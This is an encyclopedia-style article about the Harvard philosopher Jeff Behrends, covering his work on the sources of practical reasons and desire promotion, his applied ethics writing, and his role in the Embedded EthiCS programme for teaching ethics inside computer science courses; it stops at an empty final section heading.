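# Jeff Behrends: Philosopher of Practical Reasons and Former Co-Director of Embedded EthiCS at Harvard

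## Who is Jeff Behrends, and what posts has Behrends held?

Jeff Behrends is a philosopher at Harvard University who studies reasons for action, specifically what it takes for a fact to count in favour of doing something and whether that always depends on what people want. Behrends also researches and teaches the ethics of computing, especially of artificial intelligence, and is a former co-director of Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme for teaching ethics inside existing computer science courses, run by philosophers and computer scientists.

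The Harvard philosophy department's profile, *Jeff Behrends*, gives his title as "Senior Research Scholar and Associate Senior Lecturer on Philosophy", while the profile at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, also titled *Jeff Behrends*, gives it as "Senior Lecturer, Department of Philosophy". The department's version is more reliable because the post is in that department and Behrends uses the longer title himself. The Center's wording is probably an older or shortened title. The department also lists him among its regular faculty. He is also a faculty adviser to Embedded EthiCS and to the Safra Center, where he once directed the work on technology.

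### Career

Behrends earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The philosophy department's placement history lists him under 2012–13, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates the degree to 2013. His dissertation was titled *A Hybrid Account of the Sources of Practical Normativity*. Practical normativity concerns people's reasons to do one thing rather than another, and its sources are what make those reasons hold. On a hybrid account, there is more than one kind of source, with some in people's desires and some elsewhere. Behrends has continued to defend a view of this kind.

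Russ Shafer-Landau supervised the thesis. He is best known for defending moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Several of his other Wisconsin students in those years wrote on the same subject. Justin Horn wrote about three challenges to moral realism, and Daniel Crow about how anyone could know moral truths if they lie outside the natural world. Behrends wrote on the related subject of reasons for action in general, which include prudential reasons as well as moral ones.

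Some of Behrends's later colleagues also came from Wisconsin's philosophy department. John Basl, with whom he has written on self-driving cars, is listed in its placement history two years before him, with a dissertation in the philosophy of biology. Matthew Kopec, listed one year before him, wrote on the rationality of groups and later became programme director of Embedded EthiCS. None of the three trained mainly in the ethics of technology.

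Behrends went from Wisconsin to a tenure-track post at Illinois State University, where he taught for three years. He joined Harvard in 2016, at first as a visiting assistant professor.

Behrends's Harvard appointments reflect the turn towards computing. Behrends was a faculty associate of the Safra Center from 2017 to 2023. In 2018–19 Behrends was also the Center's first Ethics and Technology Fellow, with partial support from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. Karoff (2019), in *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, was referring to this fellowship when he described Behrends in January 2019 as a fellow-in-residence at the Safra Center.

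By then Behrends had already taught with computer scientists as a co-instructor of "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges", a Harvard course that the artificial intelligence researcher Barbara Grosz designed in 2015. Grosz and the philosophers who taught it with her combined the technical material with real ethical problems and the philosophical theories students would need to assess them.

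Behrends later became the Safra Center's Director of Ethics and Technology Initiatives, and for a time he held that post while co-directing Embedded EthiCS. He has since left both posts for the two advisory roles. He has sat on the Center's Faculty Committee since 2024.

### The fields he works in

According to the philosophy department, Behrends has published in axiology, metaethics, normative ethics, applied ethics and applied political philosophy.

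Applied ethics takes up particular practical questions, such as whether a mother may read her fourteen-year-old's messages. A useful answer will draw on facts about teenagers and phones as well as on moral principles.

Philosophers working in normative ethics look for the principles themselves. Suppose a man tells a friend that her terrible haircut suits her. Most people would forgive him, but they might disagree about why. Some may think lies are wrong only when they do harm, and this one did none, while others may think every lie wrongs the person who hears it, but kindness outweighs the wrong here. These explanations imply different conclusions about other lies, so it matters which is correct.

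Metaethics is the study of what moral and other normative claims are about, what makes them true and how we could know them. For example, two diners who leave a restaurant without tipping might agree on the bill, the service and what the waiter earns, but disagree about whether they did wrong. If they disagreed about the total on the bill, one of them would be mistaken, and they could check. Is one of them mistaken about the tip? If so, what makes that person mistaken, and what would count as checking? Someone can have firm views about tipping without knowing how to answer these questions.

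Axiology fits less neatly beside these three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, it mainly classifies which things are good and how good they are. One of its traditional questions is whether value lies in psychological states, such as enjoyment, or in objective states of the world. The encyclopedia treats axiology as part of a wider theory of value that includes questions from both normative ethics and metaethics.

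### What a normative reason is

Nearly all of Behrends's theoretical work involves the notion of a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone to do it. For example, the fact that milk has gone sour is a reason not to pour it into tea, even for someone who has not smelled it and is about to pour. If she does not add the milk because she prefers her tea black, she does what the reason favours, but not because the milk is sour. Philosophers distinguish the case for doing something from the explanation of why someone did it, and they use the word "normative" only for the former.

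A reason in this sense can also be outweighed. The cold is a reason to stay at home and a friend's birthday is a reason to go out, and the cold still counts as a reason for someone who decides to go. This makes reasons useful as a basic unit in ethics, since they allow a philosopher to describe the considerations on each side of a hard choice.

Artūrs Logins, in a book that surveys contemporary theories of normative reasons, defines them more broadly as considerations that count in favour of an action, a belief or an emotion. For example, wet pavements are a reason to believe that it has rained. Logins himself proposes that reasons are appropriate answers to a certain kind of "why" question, such as "Why should I do this?". Behrends is mainly concerned with practical reasons, the ones that bear on action.

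The sour milk example raises the problem that has occupied Behrends longest. Does the sourness count against pouring the milk only because the drinker wants pleasant tea and a quiet stomach? If all reasons depend on desires in this way, someone with strange enough desires could have no reason to avoid agony or to help a drowning child. But if none do, it is hard to explain why one person has a reason to go to the opera and another, who loathes it, has none. Behrends places his work on these questions where the theory of normativity meets traditional normative ethics. The example suggests why, since a claim about what reasons depend on has consequences for which reasons people have.

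### Early work on "good for"

Before he finished his doctorate, Behrends published an article on a different relation, that of being good *for* someone. Philosophers distinguish this from simply being good. Winning a scholarship, for example, may be good for a student whether or not it makes the world better.

Connie Rosati, in *Welfare and Rational Fit*, sets out several things that a speaker might mean by "good for". Sandpaper is good for smoothing wood, in that it serves the purpose. Regular oil changes are good for a car, in that they keep it in the state its users want. A late goal is good from the point of view of the team that scored it. Friendship is good for a person in that it contributes to that person's welfare, which is the sense that most interests moral philosophers.

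In *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, Guy Fletcher divides the third of these uses further. Calling something good from a person's perspective might mean only that the person believes it is good, or it might mean that the person has reasons to favour it, which philosophers call agent-relative value. Fletcher distinguishes both from the claim that the thing adds to the person's well-being. For example, a father has special reason to hope that his daughter's business does well after his death, but its success then may add nothing to his life.

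In *A New Argument for the Multiplicity of the Good-for Relation* (2011), Behrends argues that there is more than one good-for relation. If he is right, two people can argue about whether something is good for a third person without disagreeing, because one is thinking of that person's welfare and the other of what that person has reason to want. A theory of well-being would then have to specify which relation it describes before anyone could test it against examples. The topic is closely related to his later work on practical reasons, since at least one of the candidate relations depends on what reasons a person has.

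### Caregiving and the school curriculum

His work includes applied political philosophy. In *Home Economics for Gender Justice?*, Behrends and Schouten (2017) ask whether schools should bring back compulsory home economics to reduce inequality between women and men. Gina Schouten is a political philosopher who had written her dissertation at Wisconsin on the gendered division of labour.

The proposal they examine is to teach everyone to do housework and caregiving. The reasoning is that women do more of this work than men partly because their upbringing prepares them better for it, so teaching everyone should reduce the imbalance. The curricula are gender-neutral, with boys and girls taking the same lessons.

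Behrends and Schouten think this would probably fail and might make matters worse. They compare it to family leave, where a policy that treats mothers and fathers identically can entrench the pattern it was meant to break. The research they cite includes a paper by the economists Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns on university rules that give new parents of either sex extra time before a tenure decision. The economists found that these rules raised men's chances of tenure and lowered women's in the departments that adopted them.

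The parallel is imperfect because parents choose whether to take leave and how to spend it, whereas pupils have no choice about a compulsory class. If a neutral class fails as neutral leave does, it must be for a reason that doesn't depend on choice. The original proposal contains a plausible one. If girls arrive better prepared for caregiving, teaching everyone the same lesson can leave the gap between them and the boys unchanged.

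Behrends and Schouten think it would work better to give all boys, and only boys, compulsory instruction in caregiving. They conclude only that people have good reason to consider such a programme seriously to the extent that they value education as a means to gender equality. Someone who thinks schools should not pursue that aim can accept the whole argument and still reject the policy. Behrends and Schouten also do not deny that a gender-neutral course might be worth having for other reasons.

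An obvious objection is that a boys-only class builds gender categories into the timetable when egalitarians should want to weaken them. Behrends and Schouten admit some discomfort with this. They reply that they are doing "non-ideal theory", which looks for ways to improve the world as it is, and that policies may have to target the same categories that sustain the injustice. For transgender pupils, they would go by each pupil's own gender identification, and pupils who identify as neither boys nor girls could choose whether to take part. Whether the lessons would change how grown men divide the housework is a factual question that the philosophical argument cannot settle.

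The article came out in March 2017, months after Behrends arrived at Harvard. Like his later applied work, it asks whether an attractive remedy would do what its supporters want. Since then, most of his applied writing has been about computing, including the articles with Basl on autonomous vehicles. Some of it addresses his own profession. In August 2025, he and six other philosophers from Harvard and Northeastern University published a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025), *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, discusses what philosophy departments stand to gain from teaching ethics inside computer science courses.

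## What does Behrends argue about where reasons for action come from?

If desires give people reasons, some relation between an act and a desire must make the desire a reason for the act. This relation is usually called promotion. An act promotes a desire when it advances what is desired, as buying flour does for someone who wants to bake bread. Behrends has written several papers on promotion with Joshua DiPaolo. In papers he wrote alone, he asks whether every reason depends on a desire.

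### What it takes to promote a desire

Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder each proposed that an act promotes a desire if it makes the desired outcome more likely than some baseline. They chose different baselines:

- **Finlay:** the outcome's chance if the agent had not done the act, given whatever she would have done instead.
- **Schroeder:** the outcome's chance if the agent had done nothing at all.

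Suppose a woman wants to catch a train. She has a 0.8 chance of catching it if she runs and no chance if she stands still. If she didn't run, she would take a taxi, which would give her a 0.9 chance. Running promotes her desire on Schroeder's account, because it gives her a better chance than standing still, but not on Finlay's, because it gives her a worse chance than the taxi she would otherwise take.

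In *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) argue that both accounts fail. In their case "Buttons", Debbie has three buttons. Buttons A and B each guarantee that she gets what she wants, and button C guarantees that she does not. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B. Her chance of success would have been 1 anyway, so pressing A did not raise it. On Finlay's account she therefore has not promoted her desire, even though pressing A got her what she wanted.

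A defender of Finlay might accept this result, since Debbie would have lost nothing by not pressing A. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that she has more reason to press A than to press C, so she must have some reason to press A. If reasons of this kind require promotion, Finlay's account implies that she has none. Oddly, the account also makes whether A promotes her desire depend on which button she would otherwise have pressed, although A works the same way each time. Had Debbie been about to press C instead of B, pressing A would have raised the chance of fulfilling her desire from 0 to 1.

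Schroeder can avoid this problem if Debbie would get nothing by not pressing any button. Behrends and DiPaolo offer two other cases against his view. In "Buttons 2", Julie presses the only button and gets what she wants, but a man called Black would have arranged the same outcome if she hadn't. As before, pressing the button doesn't raise the probability that she gets what she wants. This case also counts against Finlay's view, but it relies on the intuition that Julie's act still counts as promotion when a backup is in place but never acts, and not everyone shares that intuition.

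"Do Nothing" is harder for Schroeder to answer. Austin wants something to be true later, and Black has arranged things so that it will be true only if Austin does nothing in the meantime. Austin clearly has a reason to do nothing. But Schroeder's baseline is doing nothing, so he has to compare doing nothing with itself, which gives a difference of 0. His account therefore implies that no one could ever have a desire-based reason to do nothing, but a birdwatcher who wants a heron to stay has an excellent reason to keep still. Finlay's baseline handles Austin's case correctly because any other behaviour would have reduced the chance to 0.

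Behrends and DiPaolo concluded that promotion might not be a matter of probability at all. Five years later, in *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), they set out two questions that any probabilistic account has to answer. The Baseline Question is what the act must make the outcome more likely than. The Interpretation Question is what kind of probability is involved.

They reject Finlay's and Schroeder's answers to the Baseline Question, as well as one from D. Justin Coates, who tried to exclude outside interference such as Black's. Coates measures an act against the outcome's "antecedent intrinsic probability". For example, a fair die has an intrinsic probability of 1/6 of landing on 3, even if God would make it land on 3 every time.

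The Interpretation Question is no easier to answer. One candidate is objective chance, the probability an event has regardless of what anyone believes. But if the world is deterministic, and determinism leaves no room for chances between 0 and 1, then no act ever raises an objective chance, so no one ever promotes anything. Another candidate is the agent's own confidence. But Schroeder is concerned with objective reasons, and rubbing a lucky coin may raise a gambler's confidence without helping her to win. The remaining candidate is the probability that the evidence supports. Here Behrends and DiPaolo see problems with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when the evidence favours none of them. They conclude only that no one has yet offered a satisfactory probabilistic account.

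### Replies from Sharadin, Fischer and Lin

Nathaniel Sharadin agrees that promotion is not purely a matter of probability, but his argument uses desires that cannot come true. Suppose Agatha wants to have no desires, and Buddhist training would reduce her desires from 511 to 499. Sharadin thinks she has a reason to take the training because it promotes her desire, even though her chance of having no desires stays at 0. He proposes that an act can promote a desire either by making it more likely to come true or by making the world fit it better.

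Behrends and DiPaolo had criticized probabilistic accounts themselves, but they objected to this argument. In *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, DiPaolo and Behrends (2015) point out that someone like Agatha probably also wants to have fewer desires, and the training would satisfy that desire outright. If we stipulate that she has no such desire, it is no longer obvious that she has a reason to train. They recommend a principle they call "Check the Neighborhood," which says to check whether a related desire would explain a reason equally well before deciding that the reason comes from one particular desire.

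Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, accepts the principle but thinks the problem then arises elsewhere. He switches to an agent who wants none of her desires ever to be satisfied. She may well also want fewer of them to be satisfied, but her reason for this second desire still needs explaining. Sharadin answers that it promotes the first. Since the first desire is impossible to satisfy, promoting it cannot mean making its satisfaction more likely.

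This works only if all reasons involve promotion, including reasons to have a desire. Sharadin has argued against this assumption elsewhere, but he relies on it here because DiPaolo and Behrends did too. Without it, the impossible desire could make the modest one reasonable in some other way.

Stefan Fischer (2017) defends the probabilistic approach in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*. He starts from the idea that desires give us reasons because our acts affect whether we get what we want. He imagines wanting only to read a letter today. If he doesn't fetch it from the post box, his wife will bring it to him, so he has no reason to fetch it. Doing so would change only how he comes to read it. Likewise, a hiker who cares only about reaching the summit has no reason to prefer one of four routes that all lead there. Fischer suspects that our intuitions mislead us in such cases because causing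 an outcome and making it more likely usually go together.

This is a good reply to "Buttons 2", where Julie would have got what she wanted anyway. It helps Finlay less in "Buttons", because C was also available and Debbie had an obvious reason to avoid it. In "Do Nothing", Fischer's idea counts against Schroeder's account, which Fischer wants to defend. Austin's staying still determines whether he gets what he wants, but it makes no difference when measured against Schroeder's baseline.

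In *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, Lin (2018) proposes a different baseline: an act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than it was before. This works for Austin's case. If there was an even chance beforehand that he would stay still, staying still raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. But in "Buttons 2" the outcome may have been certain from the start, in which case Julie's act doesn't make it more likely. A defender of the simple account would have to agree with Fischer that she promotes nothing, or deny that the outcome was already certain.

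### Three views of the source of reasons

A theory of promotion can settle which desire-based reasons people have, but not whether all reasons are desire-based. Behrends takes the names of the main positions on that question from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Source Internalism is the view that every practical reason holds because of its relation to what agents desire, or would desire under specified conditions. Source Externalism is the view that no practical reason depends on desires in that way. Behrends has defended Source Hybridism, the view that some practical reasons depend on desires in that way and others do not, since his dissertation.

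Internalists can begin with Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates it. Both are invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks, and the difference seems to come from what they want. The standard objection to internalism is that some reasons, such as the reason to help a drowning child, should not depend on anyone's psychology.

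### Parfit's All or None Argument

Derek Parfit pressed this objection further than most. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, examines an argument of Parfit's which, if it works, rules out hybridism as well as internalism. It concerns things people want for their own sake, and specifically what they would still want after ideal deliberation, which means roughly thinking the matter through carefully and with full information. In outline:

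1. If desires give us reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil desires of this kind. What the desires are *for* is irrelevant.
2. So either all such desires give us reasons or none do.
3. If all of them did, we could have decisive reasons to cause ourselves agony for its own sake, to waste our lives or to pursue other bad or worthless aims.
4. We could not have decisive reasons to do those things.
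5. So no desire gives us any reason.

Parfit supports the third and fourth steps with an imagined agent who wants to be in agony at some future time. She wants the agony for its own sake, not for sexual pleasure or because she thinks she deserves it. None of her other aims conflict with this desire, and she would still have it after ideal deliberation. If all reasons come from desires, she seems to have decisive reason to bring the agony about. Parfit and Behrends both find that unbelievable.

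Her desire is hard for an internalist to disqualify. It has already survived ideal deliberation, and a rule that desires count only when they fit the agent's values would not exclude it, because her values are just as strange. Excluding it because it is a desire for agony would mean giving up the internalist's own explanation of Ronnie's case, which is that dancing matters because Ronnie wants to dance, not because dancing is worthwhile.

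Behrends finds a mistake in the second step. If a prisoner wants to visit Seattle but can do nothing to get there, that desire gives him no reason to do anything. Parfit should therefore have written that all such desires *could* give us reasons or that none could. The correction doesn't help internalists, because the agent who wants agony can get it.

### The answers open to internalists

One possible answer draws on Sharon Street, an internalist who, like Parfit, thinks that being in pain involves disliking a sensation. If the agent will dislike what she feels, perhaps that dislike gives her a reason to avoid it. Behrends replies that the dislike begins only when the pain does, so it can give her a reason to stop the agony but not to avoid starting it. This reply assumes that only present desires give reasons. Behrends thinks the best version of internalism would include that assumption,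 but he does not argue for this here.

He also describes a case that doesn't involve pain, in which Beatrice wants, for its own sake, a body too thin to keep her alive. Behrends stresses that she is unlike real people with anorexia. Nothing else she wants conflicts with this aim, and other options are open to her. An internalist seems committed to saying that she has most reason to starve herself. Counting future desires would not obviously help, since she will have none if she succeeds.

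Street accepts that conclusion. She thinks that if we imagined someone so consistent and clear-headed, we would either lose our intuitions about her or come to see her as we see a climber who accepts a terrible risk of dying to reach the summit of K2. Behrends answers that we might give up trying to dissuade Beatrice without agreeing that she has most reason to go ahead. He adds that the climber, unlike Beatrice, is not certain to die, and that reaching the summit is an achievement. He ultimately thinks that if the climber is sure to die, he is making the same mistake as Beatrice, because both give up valuable lives they could have had.

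Someone who already agrees with Street will not find that last point persuasive. Behrends denies that he begs the question, since a person can have a firm view about Beatrice without holding any theory of where reasons come from. Internalists also use intuitions about cases when they decide which desires should count. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with anyone who has considered the case carefully and has a different intuition.

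Schroeder offers internalists another reply, based on his account of promotion. If an act promotes a desire by making its object even slightly more likely, almost any desire will support many acts. A woman who wants to finish a novel and a man who wants to see his grandchildren grow up both have reason to look after their health. Schroeder suggests that some reasons apply to everyone because virtually any desire would explain them. He calls such reasons massively overdetermined.

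Behrends thinks this may work for most actual people, perhaps all of them, but not for Parfit's agent, who by stipulation has no desire that avoiding agony would serve. Loosening the definition of promotion won't help, since it's hard to see how preventing agony could promote her desire for it. An internalist might object that no such person exists, but Behrends answers that a true theory of reasons is presumably necessarily true, so it has to cover every possible agent.

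An internalist might deny that the figure in Parfit's example is a possible agent. David Velleman has argued that a being counts as acting only if it has a certain desire, and at different times he has suggested that this is a desire for autonomy or for self-understanding. If the figure lacks the required desire, she is not an agent and has no reasons. Behrends observes that the required desire must be very general, since someone who doesn't want baseball cards, for example, can still be an agent. But if we add such a general desire to Parfit's example, it does not oppose the desire for agony and may even support it, because once she has resolved to bring the agony about, she would make less sense to herself if she did something else.

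### How hybridism blocks the conclusion

Behrends rejects the third step of Parfit's argument. He allows that every desire of the relevant kind could give a reason, including the desire for agony. But if hybridism is true, the agent also has a reason that does not come from her desires, presumably one to do with how bad agony is, and it can outweigh the reason her desire gives. Parfit's move from "all such desires give reasons" to "some terrible desires could give decisive reasons" leaves out any reasons there might be against acting on them.

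Behrends changes Beatrice's situation to argue that even a desire for something terrible gives some reason. In the new case, she must die either by starvation or in some other way that is just as bad for her. Her preference for starvation seems to give her more reason to choose it, so the preference must give her some reason. An externalist might answer that getting what she wants makes that death a little better for her. Behrends suggests making the alternative slightly better too, to cancel the difference. The case also shows that Parfit's fourth step is too strong, because here Beatrice does have decisive reason to pursue a terrible aim. Behrends limits the step to situations in which the terrible result is avoidable.

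He claims only that hybridism fits our intuitions about these cases better than internalism does, while allowing that Ronnie's love of dancing gives him a reason to go to the party. Internalism might still have other theoretical strengths that make up for this weakness.

### Weighing, deliberation and parsimony

In *Problems and solutions for a hybrid approach to grounding practical normativity*, Behrends (2015) defends hybridism against three objections: that hybridists cannot explain how to weigh reasons of different kinds, that their view has implausible results about deliberation, and that it is needlessly complicated.

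The worry about complexity is the easiest to answer. A theory with one source of reasons is simpler than a theory with two, but simplicity favours it only if it fits the facts about as well. The case of the agony-seeker suggests that internalism fits them less well.

A hybridist can answer the worry that people deciding what to do would have to think about their own desires, when they mostly think about the world. Ronnie, for example, thinks about the dancing. The hybridist can say that the dancing is his reason and that his desire explains why it counts as one, so he need not think about the desire.

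The objection about weighing is more serious. Suppose the badness of agony counts 100 against causing it and the agent's desire counts 60 in favour, so she should avoid the agony. If the desire were twice as strong and its weight grew in proportion, it would count 120, and she would have decisive reason to cause herself agony. Hybridism blocks Parfit's argument only if something prevents a stronger desire from outweighing the badness of agony.

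In the 2016 article, where he summarises his earlier answer, Behrends argues that we should reject any theory of weight on which the desire wins because it gives the wrong verdict, which is also why we should reject internalism. This gives us a way to choose between theories of weight, but it doesn't explain why agony outweighs the desire however strong the desire becomes. A hybridist could hold that desires only break ties between other reasons. That would fit Beatrice's forced choice, but it would be wrong about someone who very much wants to climb a hill and has sufficient reason to put up with sore feet. Or there could be a limit on how much a desire can count, but then we would want to know what sets it.

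So the verdict is an assumption here, and the account of weighing doesn't explain it. Assuming it is enough to answer Parfit, who makes the same assumption in his fourth step. The reply has less force against Street, who rejects the verdict about Beatrice. And because the verdict is assumed, hybridism is compatible with these cases but doesn't predict them.

In Chang's own version of hybridism, hybrid voluntarism, people can create reasons by committing themselves to something, but these reasons count only when the other reasons fail to settle the choice. Behrends lets desires count from the start, and he notes that his argument gives no special support to Chang's version.

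### Evolution and reasons to survive

Reasons that do not depend on desires also raise the question of how anyone could know about them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. Realists, who believe in truths about value that are independent of our attitudes, therefore have to explain how that influence relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be largely correct. Realists could instead claim that natural selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, but that is a scientific hypothesis, and it competes with the simpler hypothesis that certain attitudes just helped our ancestors survive and have children.

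Behrends responded to this dilemma in *Meta-normative Realism, Evolution, and Our Reasons to Survive*, published in Pacific Philosophical Quarterly in 2013. Realists might use survival to connect evolution with value. If people really do have reasons to survive, then attitudes that helped our ancestors survive would often have pointed them towards things they had reason to do, even though natural selection was never sensitive to reasons as such. But this explanation assumes that we have reasons to survive, and evolution would probably have led us to believe that whether or not it was true.

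## How did Behrends come to help lead Embedded EthiCS, and how does it work?

Embedded EthiCS grew out of Barbara Grosz's 2015 course "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges", which Behrends later taught with her. Karoff reports that by the course's second year, 140 students were competing for 30 places.

The course usually had four parts, each on one area of artificial intelligence. In the part on automated decisions, for example, students learned how a system can improve by trial and reward, and how engineers might use this in driverless cars. They also read some virtue ethics and discussed what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision.

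In a keynote called *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz (2023) described a class exercise in which students imagined working on the "money team" of a social media company that had just signed a client with a new fitness product. They had to list five facts about users that an algorithm could use to decide who would see the client's advertisement. The instructions did not mention ethics. Grosz and her fellow teachers noticed that even students who cared about ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when given a technical task.

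Students asked for more courses of this kind. Grosz told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that she couldn't create a specialised course for every subject, so she decided to put ethics into nearly every existing computer science course. Her colleagues liked the idea but didn't know enough ethics to teach it. According to a February 2019 report in The Harvard Crimson, a student suggested that she contact Alison Simmons, a Harvard philosophy professor. Grosz and Simmons founded the programme and ran the first modules in spring 2017.

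### Behrends's part in the programme

Behrends joined the leadership after others had founded the programme. He was co-directing it with Simmons by November 2020, when Harvard's philosophy department named them both in a news item. Simmons was still a co-director in April 2023. Behrends had left the post by July 2026.

Grosz and Simmons recruited the first philosophy graduate students to teach in computer science courses. Behrends did much to explain the method to people elsewhere. He wrote the programme's main paper, *Embedded EthiCS*, with Grosz, Simmons and four others, and it appeared in Communications of the ACM in August 2019. That October he gave a talk on the same approach, *Ethics Education in Computer Science*. The University of Toronto, which runs a similar programme, thanks Grosz and Behrends for sharing what they had learned.

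Behrends told Karoff that philosophy seems less arcane to computer science students once they have tried it. Many of them like its methods, he said, because both fields value rigorous thinking and approach problems in similar ways. Grosz stressed that computer scientists expect to be able to prove an answer correct, whereas people with different values can defend different answers to an ethical question. Behrends and Grosz can both be right, since a student may enjoy working through an argument and still be frustrated when it doesn't end in a proof.

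### How philosophers make and teach a module

A module is a short ethics unit, usually one or two class periods, built around the technical content of a course. Kate Vredenburgh, then a doctoral student in philosophy, made one for Finale Doshi-Velez's machine learning course.

The philosopher and the professor start by looking through the course material for an ethical problem that arises from it. They try to do this before the semester begins, so the philosopher has time to learn the technical side. Vredenburgh's topic was discrimination. Machine learning systems make predictions from correlations in data, and acting on some of those correlations can widen the gap between groups.

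The philosopher then chooses readings and designs a case study, class activities and an assignment. Vredenburgh's class opened with a short lecture on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, which means a practice leaves one group worse off even if nobody using it considers the trait. Students then discussed an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed in sales jobs at a large retailer and recommends fewer African-American applicants than white ones.

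Grosz, Behrends and their co-authors describe what seems to be the same module in more detail. In their case, an employer has a sound business reason for its hiring procedure, but the procedure is also a product of historical injustice. Whether this is discrimination may depend on how discrimination is defined. Anti-classification theories define it as sorting people by a trait such as race, so a procedure that ignores race may be acceptable. The same procedure may be wrong under an anti-subordination theory, which defines discrimination as keeping a disadvantaged group down.

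The class then turned to mathematical definitions of fairness, which can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from the first group and 20 from the second would do well in it. In each group, an algorithm recommends 80% of those who would do well and 20% of those who wouldn't. Its error rates are therefore the same for both groups, which is one way to define fairness. It recommends 50 people from the first group, of whom 40 would do well, and 32 from the second, of whom 16 would. Recommended applicants therefore have an 80% chance of doing well if they are from the first group and a 50% chance if they are from the second. To make those chances equal, the employer would have to accept different error rates for the two groups.

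Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that conflicts like this are unavoidable except in special cases, such as when predictions are perfect. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and a more accurate algorithm usually won't remove the need to choose. For their assignment, Vredenburgh's students played software engineers at the Department of Labor and had to defend their solution to such a problem.

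Grosz, Behrends and their co-authors found that modules work best when the professor helps to design them, attends the class and makes the assignment count towards the grade, because students then see that the professor takes the subject seriously. This work typically takes the professor about three hours. A philosopher who prepares and teaches three or four modules in a term works on them for 14 to 20 hours a week.

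Other modules follow the same pattern. In a programming languages course, students learned to verify that a program meets its technical specification, then asked what an ethical specification would look like. In a design course, students imagined they were developers who could make a website usable for disabled people, but might have to do it in their own time. The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a recent module on whether a company may hack a hacker to get its data back.

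Discussion is difficult in CS50, Harvard's very large introductory course, so the philosophers there put short explanations and questions into the problem sets. Students who have just written code to recover lost files, for example, have to describe a case in which recovering data would violate someone's privacy.

### Why not a separate ethics course?

The main argument in the 2019 paper is that if students forget ethics when they are absorbed in a technical task, they need to practise noticing ethical problems during technical work until it becomes a habit. Meeting such problems in many courses should also show them how widespread they are. In Karoff's article, Simmons added that a separate course can give students the impression that ethics is something to think about after the "real" work is done.

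There are also practical reasons to teach ethics within existing courses. Many computer science degrees have no room for another required course, and a philosophy department may not have enough staff to teach one to every student. Science and engineering professors are often reluctant to teach ethics themselves, so the programme sends philosophers into their classes.

Grosz and her colleagues saw students forget about ethics even in courses that combined it with technical work all term, which weakens the argument from habit. If those courses didn't form the habit, one or two classes in an ordinary programming course are unlikely to do so. The case for the method therefore depends heavily on repetition. According to the paper, no single module will be enough, but the effect should build up as students meet modules in one course after another.

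Harvard has no required core course in the ethics of computing, so how much repetition a student gets depends on which courses they take. Northeastern University combines the two approaches by having students take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before they encounter the modules.

### From four modules to 24 courses a year

One doctoral student made all four of the first modules in spring 2017. The next year, two doctoral students added ten more courses, and by February 2019 the programme was in a dozen of that semester's courses. According to Grosz, by spring 2023 it was in 11 or 12 courses a semester and had taught 125 modules to 9,500 students in 47 different courses. In August 2025, Basl and colleagues said it was usually in 24 courses a year.

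The programme tripled in its first two years and has stayed about the same size since, though not for lack of interest. Matthew Kopec, the programme director, told the Harvard Gazette in November 2025 that Grosz and Simmons once had to work hard to persuade professors, but that professors now ask for more modules than his team can run. He thinks ChatGPT changed their minds.

The number of philosophers seems to limit how many courses the programme can cover. Harvard has recently employed up to four full-time postdoctoral researchers for it. If each teaches three modules a term, they can cover 12 courses, which is about how many the programme includes.

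The method has also spread to other universities. Harvard has helped Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln start programmes in responsible computing. With money from the National Science Foundation, it has helped nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions pilot programmes on the ethics of AI.

### The case to philosophy departments

In their guest post on Daily Nous, Behrends, Kopec and five philosophers from Northeastern try to persuade other philosophers to do this work. They point out that older professions such as medicine, law and aviation have established norms and policies for dealing with ethical problems, which trainees learn. Most of computing has nothing comparable. Many computer scientists would like a procedure for choosing between measures of fairness, for example, but they also understand why nobody has one. The authors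 argue that until such norms exist, students need to be able to reason through these problems themselves, and that philosophers are well placed to teach them how.

This is a good reason to teach ethical reasoning, but the same gap may make that reasoning harder to use. A doctor who refuses to do something can point to professional rules and a licensing body. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics, but programmers generally don't need a licence that they could lose by breaking it, so an engineer who objects to a project may have only a good argument to rely on.

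The authors also describe what departments can gain. Grants are available to fund postdoctoral researchers and release staff from other teaching. At Northeastern, the philosophy and computer science departments jointly hired two permanent teachers after a successful pilot, and the philosophy department later hired another philosopher with the engineering college. Northeastern's combined major in computer science and philosophy has more than 200 students. The authors don't credit the modules directly for the major, but they say the modules built the relationship between the departments that made it possible. Working with computer scientists can also lead to new research questions and joint grants.

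They admit that good modules are hard to make, because the philosopher has to learn the technical material, choose philosophical ideas that suit it and get students to take the class seriously. All seven authors work on such programmes, so unsurprisingly they think the effort is worthwhile. Their examples of new posts and majors are concrete but come from places where the programme succeeded.

### What students learn

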